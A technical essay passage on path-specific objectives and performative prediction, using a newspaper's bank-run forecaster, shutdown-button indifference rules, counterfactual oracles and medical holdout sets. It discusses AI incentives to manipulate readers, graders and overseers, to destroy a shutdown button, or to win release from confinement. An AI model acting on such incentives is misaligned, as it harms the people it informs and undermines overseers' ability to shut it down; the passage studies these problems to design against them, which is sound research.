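Natural candidates for a predictor's default output are no forecast, a constant, or an older model's forecast. The predictor's best forecast is the probability of a run under the chosen default, but readers react to that forecast rather than to the default.

| Default output | Withdrawals in the calculation | Published forecast | True probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
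| Withheld, to readers used to silence | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Withheld, to readers who expect a daily forecast | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| A constant 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.585 |
| An older model's forecast of 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.536 |

Withholding the forecast is neutral only to readers who didn't expect one, though it seems the most neutral choice. If the newspaper has printed a forecast every morning for years, readers may take a blank space to mean the news is too bad to print. The 0.40 in the table is an invented figure for that case. The newspaper can try out withholding by printing no forecast on some days.

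A constant has no such ambiguity, but the designer has to choose it, and the choice affects what the predictor publishes. A default of 0 leads it to publish 0.2, and a default of 1 leads it to publish 0.9, so the designer takes over the influence that the predictor gave up. Readers would also learn to ignore a number that never changed, so their reaction in the first week is a poor guide to their reaction a year later.

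An older model's forecast is a practical choice because readers have already reacted to it, so the newspaper has records of what they did. However, those records contain the older model's influence. If the older model maximised the uncut score, it published 1 and frightened everybody. The new model has no incentive to frighten anyone, but it will still publish 0.9 because that is the risk among readers the older model frightened.

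The problem can also build up slowly. Suppose the first cut predictor takes silence as its default and publishes 0.3, and each later release takes its predecessor's forecast as the default. The published forecasts are then 0.3, 0.41, 0.487, 0.541 and so on, approaching 2/3. If each release is scored only on its own forecasts, none gains by influencing readers, but the risk of a run still rises with each release.

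### A baseline taken from the system's own behaviour

At the end of that sequence, the default forecast and the published forecast coincide. Taylor and Olah's rule, from *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, has this property for any action. Let A be the action, B the variable whose influence the system should ignore, C the outcome and U(C) its utility. For two probability distributions over actions, d and d′, define

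v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The calculation uses two separate draws, A only to set B, and A′ to affect the outcome by every other route. The distribution d is optimal if no d′ makes v_d(d′) higher than v_d(d). The system then behaves as well as it can given the values of B that its own behaviour produces, while treating those values as beyond its control.

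The definition is circular, so it isn't obvious that any d satisfies it. Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that one does. For a finite list of actions, the argument is as follows.

1. The possible distributions over actions form a closed, bounded set without holes or dents, since any mixture of two distributions is again a distribution.
2. For each d, consider all the distributions d′ that maximise v_d(d′). There is at least one, and any mixture of two maximisers is also a maximiser, because v_d(d′) is an average over the actions in d′.
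3. Small changes in d and d′ change v_d(d′) only slightly. So if a sequence of distributions d approaches a limit, and their maximisers approach a limit too, the second limit maximises against the first. This is the "closed graph" that the theorem requires.
4. Kakutani's theorem then says that some d is among its own maximisers.

The solution may have to be a mixture of actions, as in the shutdown-button example above. Taylor's full version has two more actions, numbered 2 and 4 here.

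| Action | Button as a result | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shut down immediately | unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| 2. Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 |
| 3. Make 10 paperclips, which gets the AI shut down | pressed | 10 | 0 |
| 4. Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | unpressed | 9 | 0 |

The additions don't change the solution, which is still an even mixture of actions 1 and 3. Action 4 leaves the button unpressed, which makes action 3 better, and action 2 gets it pressed, which makes action 1 better. If the button is pressed half the time, actions 1 and 3 are each worth 5, action 2 is worth 2.5, and action 4 is worth 4.5.

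An ordinary maximiser would destroy the button, because that is worth 9 in reality and nothing else is worth more than 5. The rule prevents this, but the mixture that replaces it has a calculated utility of 5 and a real utility of 0, because nobody has pressed the button when the AI shuts down, and somebody does when it makes paperclips.

The rule gives a more attractive result in the bank example. If readers react to q, the forecast that scores best is 0.2 + 0.7q, so the only solution is the self-consistent forecast of 2/3. Unlike the forecast of 0.3 under a withheld default, this forecast is accurate after publication, but it also makes a run more likely, at 2/3 instead of 0.41. In Hudson's intensive care unit, where extra care starts above a predicted risk of 70%, the rule has no exact solution. Step 3 fails because an arbitrarily small change in the forecast can make the risk jump. If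 forecasts must be whole percentages, a solution exists again, but it is the rather absurd one of announcing 70% with probability 0.72 and 71% with probability 0.28.

### A second distribution, fixed in advance

Armstrong answered within weeks with what he considered the more obvious method. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* keeps the two draws but takes the one that sets B from a distribution R′ that the designer fixes beforehand. The AI chooses the action a that maximises

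Σ_b P(b) E[U | B = b, A = a], with P(b) = Σ_a′ R′(a′) P(B = b | A = a′).

R′ could avoid the circularity either by putting all its weight on a default action, which makes the approach close to a policy baseline, or by spreading the weight evenly over all actions.

Taylor objected that a distribution fixed in advance may not resemble what the AI actually does. If R′ consists of random actions, and random actions never cause anybody to press the shutdown button, the AI will be confident that the button will stay unpressed. It will then not check the button, even when its actual behaviour is leading people to try to press it. Armstrong suggested repeating the calculation at every step, using the AI's real past actions and replacing only its next action with a random one. Taylor worried that an AI might then prefer to rewrite itself so that it never updated its early estimate of P(b).

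Armstrong's follow-up post, *Games for factoring out variables*, describes all these rules as one agent choosing moves for two players. One player acts on the world, and the other only sets B. An ordinary maximiser must give both players the same move. Taylor and Olah's solutions are the symmetric Nash equilibria of the game, in which both players use the same mixture of moves and neither could gain by changing it alone. Armstrong's own rule gives the second player a fixed policy.

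He also shows how badly any rule of this kind can do in reality. Suppose that turning left or right actually loses a large amount W, while staying put loses 1. The calculation can still rate turning left very highly if B takes the value that turning right would have produced, and vice versa. A system following any rule that separates the two players then turns left or right, and loses W. Farquhar and colleagues accept low real returns as intended, since by assumption the designer cares about more than the reward. That is a good answer when the system only forgoes a gain, such as the paperclips from a destroyed button, but it is less reassuring when the system incurs a loss that it could have foreseen.

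Three years later, a commenter pointed out another weakness in Armstrong's formula: it conditions on B = b, where Taylor and Olah's formula intervenes with do(B). Suppose an AI enters a lottery worth 100 with a winning chance of 1 in 1,000, and arranges to press the button if it loses. An unpressed button is then proof that it won. If P(b) gives "unpressed" a weight of one half, Armstrong's formula values the plan at about 50. Under do(B = unpressed), the button is set from outside, so its state is not evidence about the lottery, and the plan is worth 0.1. Armstrong's later *Simplified explanation of stratification* deals with the same problem by giving the lottery the probability it has under a default action. A path-specific objective also avoids the problem, because it replaces the input to a function instead of conditioning on its value.

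### Evidence that the system did not cause

Severing B from its causes also has a drawback, which came up in the discussion of Taylor's post. Suppose someone flips a fair coin, the AI sees the result and makes either a paperclip or a staple, and the button is then pressed if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth α if the button is pressed, a staple is worth β if it isn't, and everything else is worth nothing. The sensible policy is to make paperclips on heads and staples on tails, which earns (α + β)/2 on average.

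Taylor and Olah's rule doesn't produce this policy. It treats the button as pressed half the time whatever the coin shows, so a paperclip is worth α/2 and a staple β/2. If α is larger than β, the AI always makes a paperclip and earns α/2 on average. One reply was that the designers had asked for this, since the coin matters only through its effect on the button. But designers might want an AI to act on evidence that the button will be pressed. If it noticed its overseers preparing to shut it down, it might usefully stop doing damage before they reached the button, without trying to change their minds.

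Other baselines have the same defect to the extent that they leave out what the system has observed. A fixed value leaves out all of it. The button is unpressed when the coin lands and stays unpressed in the calculation, so the AI makes staples even on heads. A state baseline works only if the designer's rule takes the coin as an input. The policy baseline conditions on the whole present state, so once the AI has seen heads, the button is pressed in the calculation and the AI makes a paperclip.

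Suppose that the bank forecaster's 0.1 for silent readers is an average. On a third of mornings a rumour is already spreading and adds 0.3 to the risk, and on the others nothing adds to it. A predictor that uses the average as its baseline publishes 0.3 every day. A predictor whose baseline takes the morning's rumours into account publishes 0.5 when there is a rumour and 0.2 when there isn't, which improves its expected score in the cut calculation from −0.21 to −0.19. The predictor doesn't cause the rumours, so reacting to them makes it no less safe.

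Conditioning on the present doesn't solve the problem for an AI that plans before the coin lands. If z̄ is drawn separately from the policy baseline's distribution, it again takes the value "pressed" half the time, independently of the coin in the rest of the calculation. With α above β, the AI would then prefer to commit itself to paperclips in advance, which is the instability that worried Taylor. The definition of the path-specific objective avoids this by using the same noise for the real and default branches, so the coin that decides whether the button is pressed is the same one the AI will later see. A designer who estimates z̄ by independent sampling loses that link.

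Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, treat a related rule, causal indifference, as a special case of a path-specific objective. Let H be the human's instruction, with H = 0 a request to shut down. The AI maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)],

where Rᴺ rewards its normal task and Rˢ rewards shutting down. Keeping both values of H in play has a real benefit, since the AI prepares for either instruction and avoids building helpers that would refuse to shut down. A baseline of "no request" alone would give it no reason to. But the two weights are constants, so the AI gives a request the same weight on a quiet afternoon as when its overseer is walking towards the switch.

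Every baseline that meets the first condition ignores, by design, evidence about effects that the system did cause. Taylor's *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* describes a possible consequence. The AI acts as if the button had nothing to do with people's wish to press it, so it will accept bets that only make sense on that belief. The bank predictor has the same weakness. Anyone who could buy a bet on a run at its published price of 0.3 would win 41% of the time.

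Taylor's other problem is more worrying. The calculation includes cases in which people try to press the button, the button doesn't move, and they resort to bombs. This gives the AI a reason to prevent the bombing, for instance by manipulating people beforehand. A policy baseline can produce the same mismatch, because the button's value comes from a world where nobody was angry, while the people in the calculation are as angry as the AI's real actions made them. No choice of z̄ for the button alone would fix this, so the designer would also have to cut the path to people's anger.

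## Which paths may be cut, and which must be kept?

A good baseline for one variable, such as the shutdown button, doesn't block the paths that bypass that variable. A forecast can affect its own score by four routes.

| Route | Credit that a cut removes | What remains to optimise |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast → score | Credit for matching the outcome | Nothing, or only influence if other routes stay open |
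| Forecast → readers → outcome → score | Credit for making the outcome easier to predict | The match with the outcome under the default |
| Forecast → whoever records the outcome → score | Credit for swaying the record | The match with the record an unswayed person would make |
| Forecast → later data and users → later scores | Credit for easier questions tomorrow | Today's score |

The direct route from the forecast to the score must be kept. Suppose the designer of the bank predictor cuts only this route, so the score uses an older model's forecast of 0.4 in place of the printed one. If a run has probability r, the expected score is −0.36r − 0.16(1 − r), or −0.16 − 0.2r. The printed forecast can now change the score only by influencing readers, so the predictor prints 0 to keep them calm and lower r. If the older forecast was 0.6, the expected score is −0.36 + 0.2r, and the predictor prints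 1 to start a run. If the designer also cuts the readers' route, every printed forecast gets the same expected score and the predictor has nothing to learn.

Everitt and colleagues redesign a system that recommends posts so that it earns reward for the clicks a separate model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. The graph then admits no incentive to control the user's opinions. It does admit an incentive to control the predicted clicks, so the system still has a reason to choose posts the user would like.

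The third route is easy to overlook because designers tend to treat the recorded outcome as the outcome itself. Suppose the newspaper's business editor records whether a run took place. When the evidence is ambiguous (queues form, but the bank stays open), the editor defers to the paper and records a run with probability q, the printed forecast. The designer has already cut the readers' route, so on clear days the calculation gives a run a probability of 0.3. If one day in five is ambiguous, the probability of a recorded run is 0.24 + 0.2q, and the best forecast is 0.233 instead of 0.3. If three days in five are ambiguous, the best forecast is 0. Here the newspaper can remove the arrow in reality as well as in the calculation, by having somebody who hasn't seen the forecast record the outcome.

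Armstrong and O'Rourke rely on a similar precaution in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Their "counterfactual oracle" is an AI that only answers questions. It earns a score only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automated system grades it. Their argument for its safety assumes that the answer cannot manipulate the grading system.

People who bet on forecasts are in much the same position as the predictor, and one of them may already have used this route by changing a temperature reading. *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (Allyn, 2026) reports that police are investigating suspected tampering at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, after a trader on the betting site Polymarket made thousands of dollars from an unusual spike in the recorded temperature. Prediction markets use the airport's sensors as official data, according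 to The Daily Beast's *Odd Weather Forecast Investigated After Polymarket Spike*.

In the fourth route, current predictions affect later ones. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model's predictions change its surroundings, which then supply the data for the next round of training. This can happen without the people in the data intending any harm. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success at school. A system that is rewarded for its performance in later rounds can exploit this cycle. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, because polarised users responded more consistently to later ones.

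Cutting the fourth route leaves the second open. *MONA* (2025) proves this for an agent trained at each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's approval. The agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, but it still has one on the state its action immediately produces. In the bank example, the path from forecast to readers to outcome falls within a single day, so a predictor that optimizes only today's score would still announce that a run is certain.

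### The tests for a delicate variable

Farquhar and colleagues propose cutting the paths to variables that are both *subtle* (it is hard to specify a reward for them) and *manipulable* (deliberate action on them can easily cause harm). They give five reasons why a variable might be subtle.

- Its values may have no agreed ordering, or it may be unethical to write one down. Nobody should be ranking users' political beliefs so that a recommender can promote the better ones.
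- An ordering may exist but be too vague for designers to state reliably. Depositors ought to worry a little about a weak bank without panicking, but it would be a brave designer who put a number on the right amount of worry.
- The designer may be unable to enforce the reward. If the variable is the code that computes the reward, a system that alters the code can also delete the penalty for altering it. The editor's record of runs raises the same problem.
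- The law may forbid the reward. Paying a system to move the price of an asset, such as the bank's shares, could amount to market manipulation.
- The designer may leave the variable out so that a larger structure works. A second system might use the variable to measure how well the first performs. In the same way, a society may ask judges to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

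Farquhar and colleagues compare manipulability with poor computer security. A program that makes users type out "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their files protects them from accidents, but it does nothing to stop somebody who wants the files gone. A password would stop both. Variables that withstand accidents but not deliberate interference suit a path-specific objective best, because removing the incentive removes only the deliberate kind. (Whether a variable does withstand accidents is the separate question of stability.)

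The designer needs to cut a path only if the variable on it is both subtle and easy to influence. A country's birth rate is subtle, because people disagree about what it should be, but a forecast about one bank can hardly move it, so the designer can leave that path alone. Other variables are easy to influence but also easy to price. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the bandwidth that a recommender's videos consume, whose cost the designer can subtract from the reward.

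### Who decides what is delicate?

The tests do not settle every case, because "harm" and "hard to specify" both depend on what people value. In Farquhar and colleagues' own recommender, for example, users who click on what they are shown become more loyal and visit more often, and users also grow more interested in the topics they see. Both changes help the recommender get clicks later. Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as delicate and cut the paths to them, but they leave the paths to loyalty open. They assume that it is wrong to try to change what people like but fine to earn their loyalty through good service.

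The graph gives no basis for calling users' preferences delicate but not their loyalty, though many people would agree with that distinction. Both lie on directed paths from recommendation to clicks. With the loyalty path open, the recommender still gains when its most predictable users visit more often and the others gradually leave. A designer worried about compulsive use, or about minority tastes disappearing from a platform, might well call loyalty delicate too.

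Fairness researchers have met the same difficulty. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes proposals that a person's sex or race should not affect a decision, or at least not along certain causal pathways. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, and the school affects the grade. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes its incentive to respond to race, but also removes information about how well applicants will do. Causal analysis can identify the pathway, but somebody still has to judge whether it is unfair.

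The bank predictor raises a smaller version of this question. Suppose that a high forecast leads the bank to borrow emergency cash, which makes a run less likely. If the predictor earned credit through this path, it would have a reason to exaggerate the danger whenever an alarm would make the bank's survival more certain, even though preventing runs seems worth rewarding. A designer who wants fewer runs could add that aim to the objective as an explicit, separate term, but the system would then manage banks instead of forecasting them.

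### A route the designer missed

In the bank example so far, the 0.7 in the risk 0.2 + 0.7q has represented the reaction of readers in general. Suppose these readers fall into two groups. Depositors add 0.2q by withdrawing money, and other banks add 0.5q by refusing to lend. The designer knows about the depositors but not the other banks.

The designer cuts the arrow from forecast to depositors and gives them their silent reaction of 0.1, as before. The remaining graph contains these paths:

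- forecast → score
- forecast → lenders → outcome → score

By the graphical criterion, the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on the depositors, since no arrow from the forecast reaches them. It admits one on the lenders and one on the outcome. The numbers show that the incentive is real. In the predictor's calculation, the probability of a run is 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.5q, so the expected score is

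−(0.3 + 0.5q) + 2q(0.3 + 0.5q) − q² = −0.3 + 0.1q.

This is highest at q = 1, where it equals −0.2. If the lenders reacted as they would to a forecast of 0, the score of the same forecast would fall to −0.7. The predictor therefore forecasts a run with certainty to frighten lenders, and the true probability of a run is 0.9, the same as with no cut. The depositors still lose their money, even though the designer's proof about them is correct.

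A partial cut achieves more when the route it misses is weaker. If the lenders add only 0.1q, the best forecast is 0.3125, and the calculation then gives a run a probability of about 0.331.

Other forecasters can also provide a missing path. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer stays hidden. The first oracle may anticipate this and forecast a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer. The newspaper has the same problem if its readers turn to a rival paper on silent mornings.

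The problem gets worse if both papers use the same model. Suppose each paper accounts for half of the readers' reaction, and training withholds one paper's forecast at a time while the other paper still prints its own. The calculated probability of a run is then 0.2 + 0.35q, where q is the forecast the shared model would print. Training that searches for the best shared policy arrives at a forecast of 0.083, which keeps readers calm enough to make survival more predictable. To remove the incentive, the designer has to withhold both forecasts at the same time in the calculation.

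### Forecasts for a world without readers

A designer who fears missing a route may prefer to cut everything except the direct arrow. One drawback is that this also removes the predictor's reason to exert influence that everybody would welcome. Suppose it could print a request on Monday for the bank to publish its loan book. On Tuesday it would then know whether the risk was 0.1 or 0.5, instead of forecasting the average of 0.3, and its expected score that day would rise from −0.21 to −0.17. If the designer has cut the route through later data, the predictor gains nothing by asking, so it won't ask if doing so has even a small downside.

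The other drawback is that readers get a forecast for a world in which they didn't read it, which can seem to defeat the purpose of a forecast. Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that people consult an oracle to be informed, and hence influenced, so influence alone cannot be the problem. *When Predictions Shape Reality* similarly mentions medical forecasts, which are often made to prevent the condition they predict.

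For a warning, though, the right forecast is often the one that would be accurate if nobody read it. Holtman observes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want predictions that prove false because somebody acted on them. In Hudson's intensive care example, the predictor with no path cut gave a risk of exactly 70%, just too low to trigger extra care. If the path from forecast to treatment is cut, with a default in which doctors see no forecast and give no extra care, the best forecast becomes 90%. The doctors then give extra care, and 20% of the patients die instead of 90%.

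This forecast scores much worse on real outcomes than the uncut predictor's, averaging −0.65 against −0.13. But it is the forecast the doctors needed, because they were deciding whether to treat, and that decision depends on the risk to an untreated patient. A hospital that chose between predictors by their track records would reject the one that saved lives.

The benefit depends on whether the default treatment matches the one the decision rule assumes. Suppose that these doctors already gave such patients extra care before the forecasts arrived. The cut predictor forecasts what would happen without the forecast, which now includes that care, so it reports a 20% risk. If the hospital then follows its rule of treating only above 70%, it withdraws the care and 90% of the patients die. The designer has cut the same arrow in both cases, but in the second the doctors mistake the risk with treatment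 for the risk without it.

The forecast also misleads people who want to know what will happen now that everyone has read it. An insurer that expects 90% of the patients to die will set aside far too much money when the doctors are about to save most of them. A depositor who would withdraw at any risk above 0.35 reads the cut forecast of 0.3 and leaves the money in the bank, although publication has raised the true risk to 0.41.

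A wrong prediction can still lead to the right decision. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies, using only the cases in which nobody saw its prediction. When people did see it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction, so a company that would have made 6 made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on unread predictions but not on published ones. Their formula implies that publishing a prediction that would have been exactly right if unread raises the profit by 30%, so the published prediction is always too low. But every profit rises by the same proportion, so an investor can still use the predictions to choose the best company, though not to decide how much to pay for it.

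Readers who need both kinds of information could instead receive a separate forecast for each possible reaction. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecast of many Covid-19 cases always leads to social distancing, which prevents them, and a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing, so many occur. No single forecast can then be correct, but a pair can, with one predicting many cases without distancing and the other predicting few cases with it. This works only if every path from forecast to outcome runs through the reaction named in the forecast. If people also stay at home on their own initiative after reading it, the forecasts will again be wrong.

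Conditional forecasts help the reader, but they can still give the predictor an incentive to influence the outcome. Suppose a patient in the intensive care unit has a 90% risk of death without extra care and a 20% risk with it. If only the forecast for the treatment the doctors choose is scored, accurate forecasts score −0.09 on average when the doctors withhold the care and −0.16 when they give it, because the outcome is more predictable at 90% risk than at 20%. The predictor can therefore improve its score by claiming that the care is useless, since the doctors then withhold it and the claim is never tested. A designer might use a path-specific objective here too, holding the doctors' choice of treatment fixed in the calculation while still publishing both forecasts.

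### Drawing the graph and measuring what is in it

All of these choices depend on the designer having the right graph. Farquhar and colleagues concede that drawing one is difficult in real settings, where it is unclear how to divide the world into variables. The lenders could have been one variable or twenty, and a designer who included them in "market conditions" might never have asked whether the forecast affects them. Everitt and colleagues are slightly more hopeful, since some arrows follow from how the designer builds the system. This is true of the arrow from forecast to score, but not of the arrows through readers and editors.

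The same software can also need different graphs in different settings. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws ordinary supervised learning without an arrow from the system's answer to the correct label. If the system forecasts a stock price and traders act on the forecast before the price is recorded, the graph needs that arrow. Inspecting the program wouldn't reveal this, because nothing inside it has changed.

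A diagram can omit a path even when everyone agrees on it. *Discovering Agents* (2022) examines the recommender that is rewarded for the clicks a model of the user predicts. If that model learned from past clicks, it learned from people whose opinions earlier recommendations had already shifted. A change in how people respond to recommendations would then change the predicted clicks, and so change what the recommender learns to show. This dependence suggests that the recommender is still exploiting its influence on people, although the diagram has no path from posts through opinions to reward. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the click model must describe the original user, without the effect of earlier posts. *Discovering Agents* objects that the diagram looks the same whether or not the model meets this condition. It counts Farquhar and colleagues' work among the applications that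 this puts in doubt, while noting that they describe the intended procedure in more detail. It proposes adding nodes for the mechanisms themselves, such as the rule by which opinions change, so that the two cases look different.

The newspaper could make this mistake by estimating the silent readers' reaction from its own archive. If the archive keeps growing while the newspaper prints the new predictor's forecasts, each forecast affects later estimates of how readers behave without one, and the causal diagram has no arrow for that effect.

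Many of the variables most worth protecting are hard to observe. Farquhar and colleagues note that the designer needs to observe the delicate variable at least partly, which is difficult when it is a belief. The newspaper can't observe depositors' nervousness directly, so it might survey them. If the survey takes place before the forecast is published and overstates the silent reaction by 0.05, the predictor prints 0.35 instead of 0.3. This error gives the predictor no reason to influence anybody. If the survey runs late and half of the respondents have already seen the forecast, the estimated reaction is 0.05 + 0.35q, and the best forecast drops to 0.25. The predictor now understates the risk to calm the people who answer the survey.

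## Can the altered score be computed from data?

If the designer cuts every route by which a forecast influences the outcome, the cut score depends on readers only through how often runs happen when they see no forecast. The newspaper can measure that by sometimes printing no forecast, so it doesn't need a survey. If the designer cuts only some of the influence that passes through readers, the score may depend on something no experiment can reveal.

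### Cutting all of a forecast's influence

Let e be the evidence, q the forecast and S(q, y) the score of that forecast when the outcome is y. Once the designer has cut all influence on the outcome, the score on any morning is S(q, Y(withheld)), where Y(withheld) is the outcome that would have followed if the newspaper had printed nothing. Its average over the noise is

E[S(q, Y(withheld)) | e] = Σ_y P(Y(withheld) = y | e) S(q, y) = Σ_y P(y | e, do(withheld)) S(q, y).

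The first step writes the average as a sum over outcomes. The second uses the definition of a potential response, whose distribution is the one an experiment would produce by withholding the forecast. For the bank run, P(run | do(withheld)) is 0.3, which gives the earlier expression −0.3(1 − q)² − 0.7q².

This formula involves only the situation in which readers see no forecast. Nobody can observe the cut score on a morning when the newspaper prints the forecast, but the newspaper can estimate its average from mornings when it withholds the forecast. The predictor still computes a forecast on those mornings, so the newspaper can wait for the outcome and score it. It can also score every other forecast the predictor might have made that day, because none of them would have changed the outcome.

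This works if the withheld mornings resemble the rest. The simplest way to ensure that is to choose them at random, independently of the evidence, the readers' mood and the forecast. The frequency of runs on withheld mornings with evidence e then estimates P(run | e, do(withheld)), for the same reason that a randomised trial can estimate a drug's effect.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle is this scheme. They call a withheld answer an "erasure", and define the reward as

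R = I × S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is the probability of an erasure times the expected score given an erasure. The oracle can't change the probability, and F doesn't depend on an answer that nobody reads, so the best answer under squared error is the expected value of F given an erasure. If the newspaper withholds one forecast in ten, the bank predictor's expected reward is 0.1 × (−q² + 0.6q − 0.3), which is still highest at q = 0.3.

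Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release the oracle from confinement, a more alarming case than the newspaper. When people are going to read the answer, the episode ends with a reward of zero before they read it, so nothing they do can raise the oracle's reward.

The scheme restricts which questions are worth asking, because somebody must be able to check the outcome after an erasure. For example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer is erased. But a single erasure can cover many questions, with the scores added together. Holtman proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the planning world, so users never lose an answer. The planning model then has to predict what happens when nobody reads the answer, and records of answers that people did read may not show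 this.

### How many forecasts to withhold

Mornings when the newspaper publishes its forecast provide no training examples. To estimate a probability of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.05, the newspaper needs 0.21/0.05² = 84 withheld mornings. That takes 840 days, about 2.3 years, if it withholds one forecast in ten, and 23 years if it withholds one in a hundred. These figures assume that the evidence is the same every morning. A newspaper that forecasts for many similar banks could pool their data and learn faster.

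*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies this trade-off in medicine. Its example is a score for the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, so fewer of those women develop the condition. A new score fitted to the resulting records would underestimate their risk. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose giving a random "holdout set" of patients no score and treating them by ordinary best practice, then fitting the next score to those patients alone. Their aim is accuracy, and they don't discuss a predictor's incentives, but they estimate the risk when no score is in use, which is exactly the quantity the cut score requires.

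For a population of N patients, of whom n go without a score, they write the total cost as

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from n holdout patients. Suppose that k₁ = 1 and k₂(n) = 100/n. The total is then n + 100N/n − 100, which is lowest at n = 10√N. A population of 10,000 needs 1,000 holdout patients, or 10%. A population of a million needs 10,000, or 1%. Larger populations can therefore learn from a smaller share of withheld scores.

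Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also prove that, if the hospital updates the score more often as the population grows, the total excess loss can grow in proportion to N^(2/3). If it never updates the score, or refits it to patients whose scores influenced their treatment, the loss grows at least in proportion to N. The proof assumes that the risks drift gradually, that prediction error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and that going without a score causes a finite loss. If it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, the hospital can't use the method, and they argue that it then accepts a worse score for everybody.

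### What spoils the withheld data

An editor who chooses which forecasts to withhold can unintentionally bias the estimate. Suppose, as before, that a rumour raises the silent risk from 0.2 to 0.5 on a third of mornings, and that the editor withholds forecasts only on mornings without a rumour. A predictor that can't see the rumours learns to publish 0.2 instead of the average silent risk, 0.3. A predictor that can see them never receives a score on mornings with a rumour, so its forecasts for those mornings are guesswork.

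It is worse if the choice depends on the forecast. Say that the editor finds high forecasts hard to print and withholds with probability 0.1 + 0.4q. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward, the expected total is

−(0.1 + 0.4q) × [(q − 0.3)² + 0.21].

This is highest at q = 0, where it is −0.030, compared with −0.046 at q = 0.3. A published forecast scores 0, which is better than the expected score of any withheld forecast, so the predictor reports q = 0 to avoid being scored. Adding a constant to make the scores positive would instead lead the predictor to exaggerate in order to be scored.

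The predictor also mustn't be able to tell which forecasts the newspaper will withhold. If the newspaper withholds every Monday and the predictor knows the date, training pushes only its Monday forecasts towards the truth, because on other days it scores 0 whatever it publishes. The forum post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* quotes the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who suggests choosing the training cases at random after the system has produced its output. If the system can't predict the choice, it can't tell the cases that train it from the cases in which people rely on it. A comment on the post adds that separate operators would have to use the same random draw, for the same reason that two newspapers sharing a model must withhold together.

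The forecast can also leak to readers on mornings when the newspaper withholds it. If it reaches a fifth of them, the probability of a run on those mornings is 0.28 + 0.14q, where q is the forecast. The best forecast then falls to 0.292, because the predictor again scores slightly better by keeping people calm. If it reaches nine tenths of them, the best forecast is 1, as it was with no cut.

Scoring published forecasts to make up for a shortage of withheld ones causes the same problem as a leak. If one forecast in ten is withheld and all of them are scored, the average probability of a run is 0.21 + 0.63q, the same as with a leak to nine tenths of readers. A method that follows the slope of the whole expected score, or a company that picks the model with the best overall record, would then favour a forecast of 1. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) warns of the same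 problem when selecting versions of a model by their errors on outcomes observed after deployment.

People can also act on what they learned from earlier forecasts. Doctors who have used a risk score for years may recognise the patients it would rate as high-risk and treat them accordingly, even without seeing a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues don't consider this serious if the change lasts, because it can then count as part of ordinary practice for the next score. That is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, but it is a problem for a path-specific objective, because published forecasts then influence later scores through what readers have learned. One remedy Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest is to have some doctors see only holdout patients.

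A hospital also cannot simply use data from patients who received a score but no treatment. Doctors had reasons for leaving those patients untreated, and those reasons may be related to the patients' risk.

### Cutting only part of the influence

Suppose printing a forecast changes what depositors believe about their bank. Worried depositors may panic and withdraw their money. They may also prepare, for instance by arranging credit elsewhere so that they need less cash if trouble comes. The designer wants to cut the path through panic but keep the path through preparation. To compute the cut score, the designer needs the outcome that would follow if depositors panicked as they would if no forecast were printed, but prepared as they would after reading it.

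Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, work out when experiments can reveal such a quantity. They call an effect *identifiable* from experiments if the results of all possible interventions on the variables determine its value uniquely. Their criterion says that the effect of X on Y along the kept paths is not identifiable if some variable W, other than X, meets three conditions:

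- a kept path runs from X to W
- a kept path runs from W to Y
- a cut path also runs from W to Y.

W is called a *recanting witness* because it behaves as if X had its new value along one path and its default value along the other, like a witness who changes their story. The effect is identifiable if there is no such variable and every variable in the model has its own independent noise. The depositors' belief is a recanting witness because the forecast affects it and it affects the outcome through both panic and preparation.

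Two invented towns show why experiments are not enough. Worried depositors panic and prepare, while calm ones do neither. The probability of a run is 0.9 if depositors panic without having prepared, 0.5 if they panic after preparing, and 0.2 if they don't panic. For simplicity, assume depositors react to whether a forecast appears, not to its value. There are three equally common kinds of morning.

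| Kind of morning | Ashford: if withheld / if printed | Milton: if withheld / if printed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | worried / calm | worried / worried |
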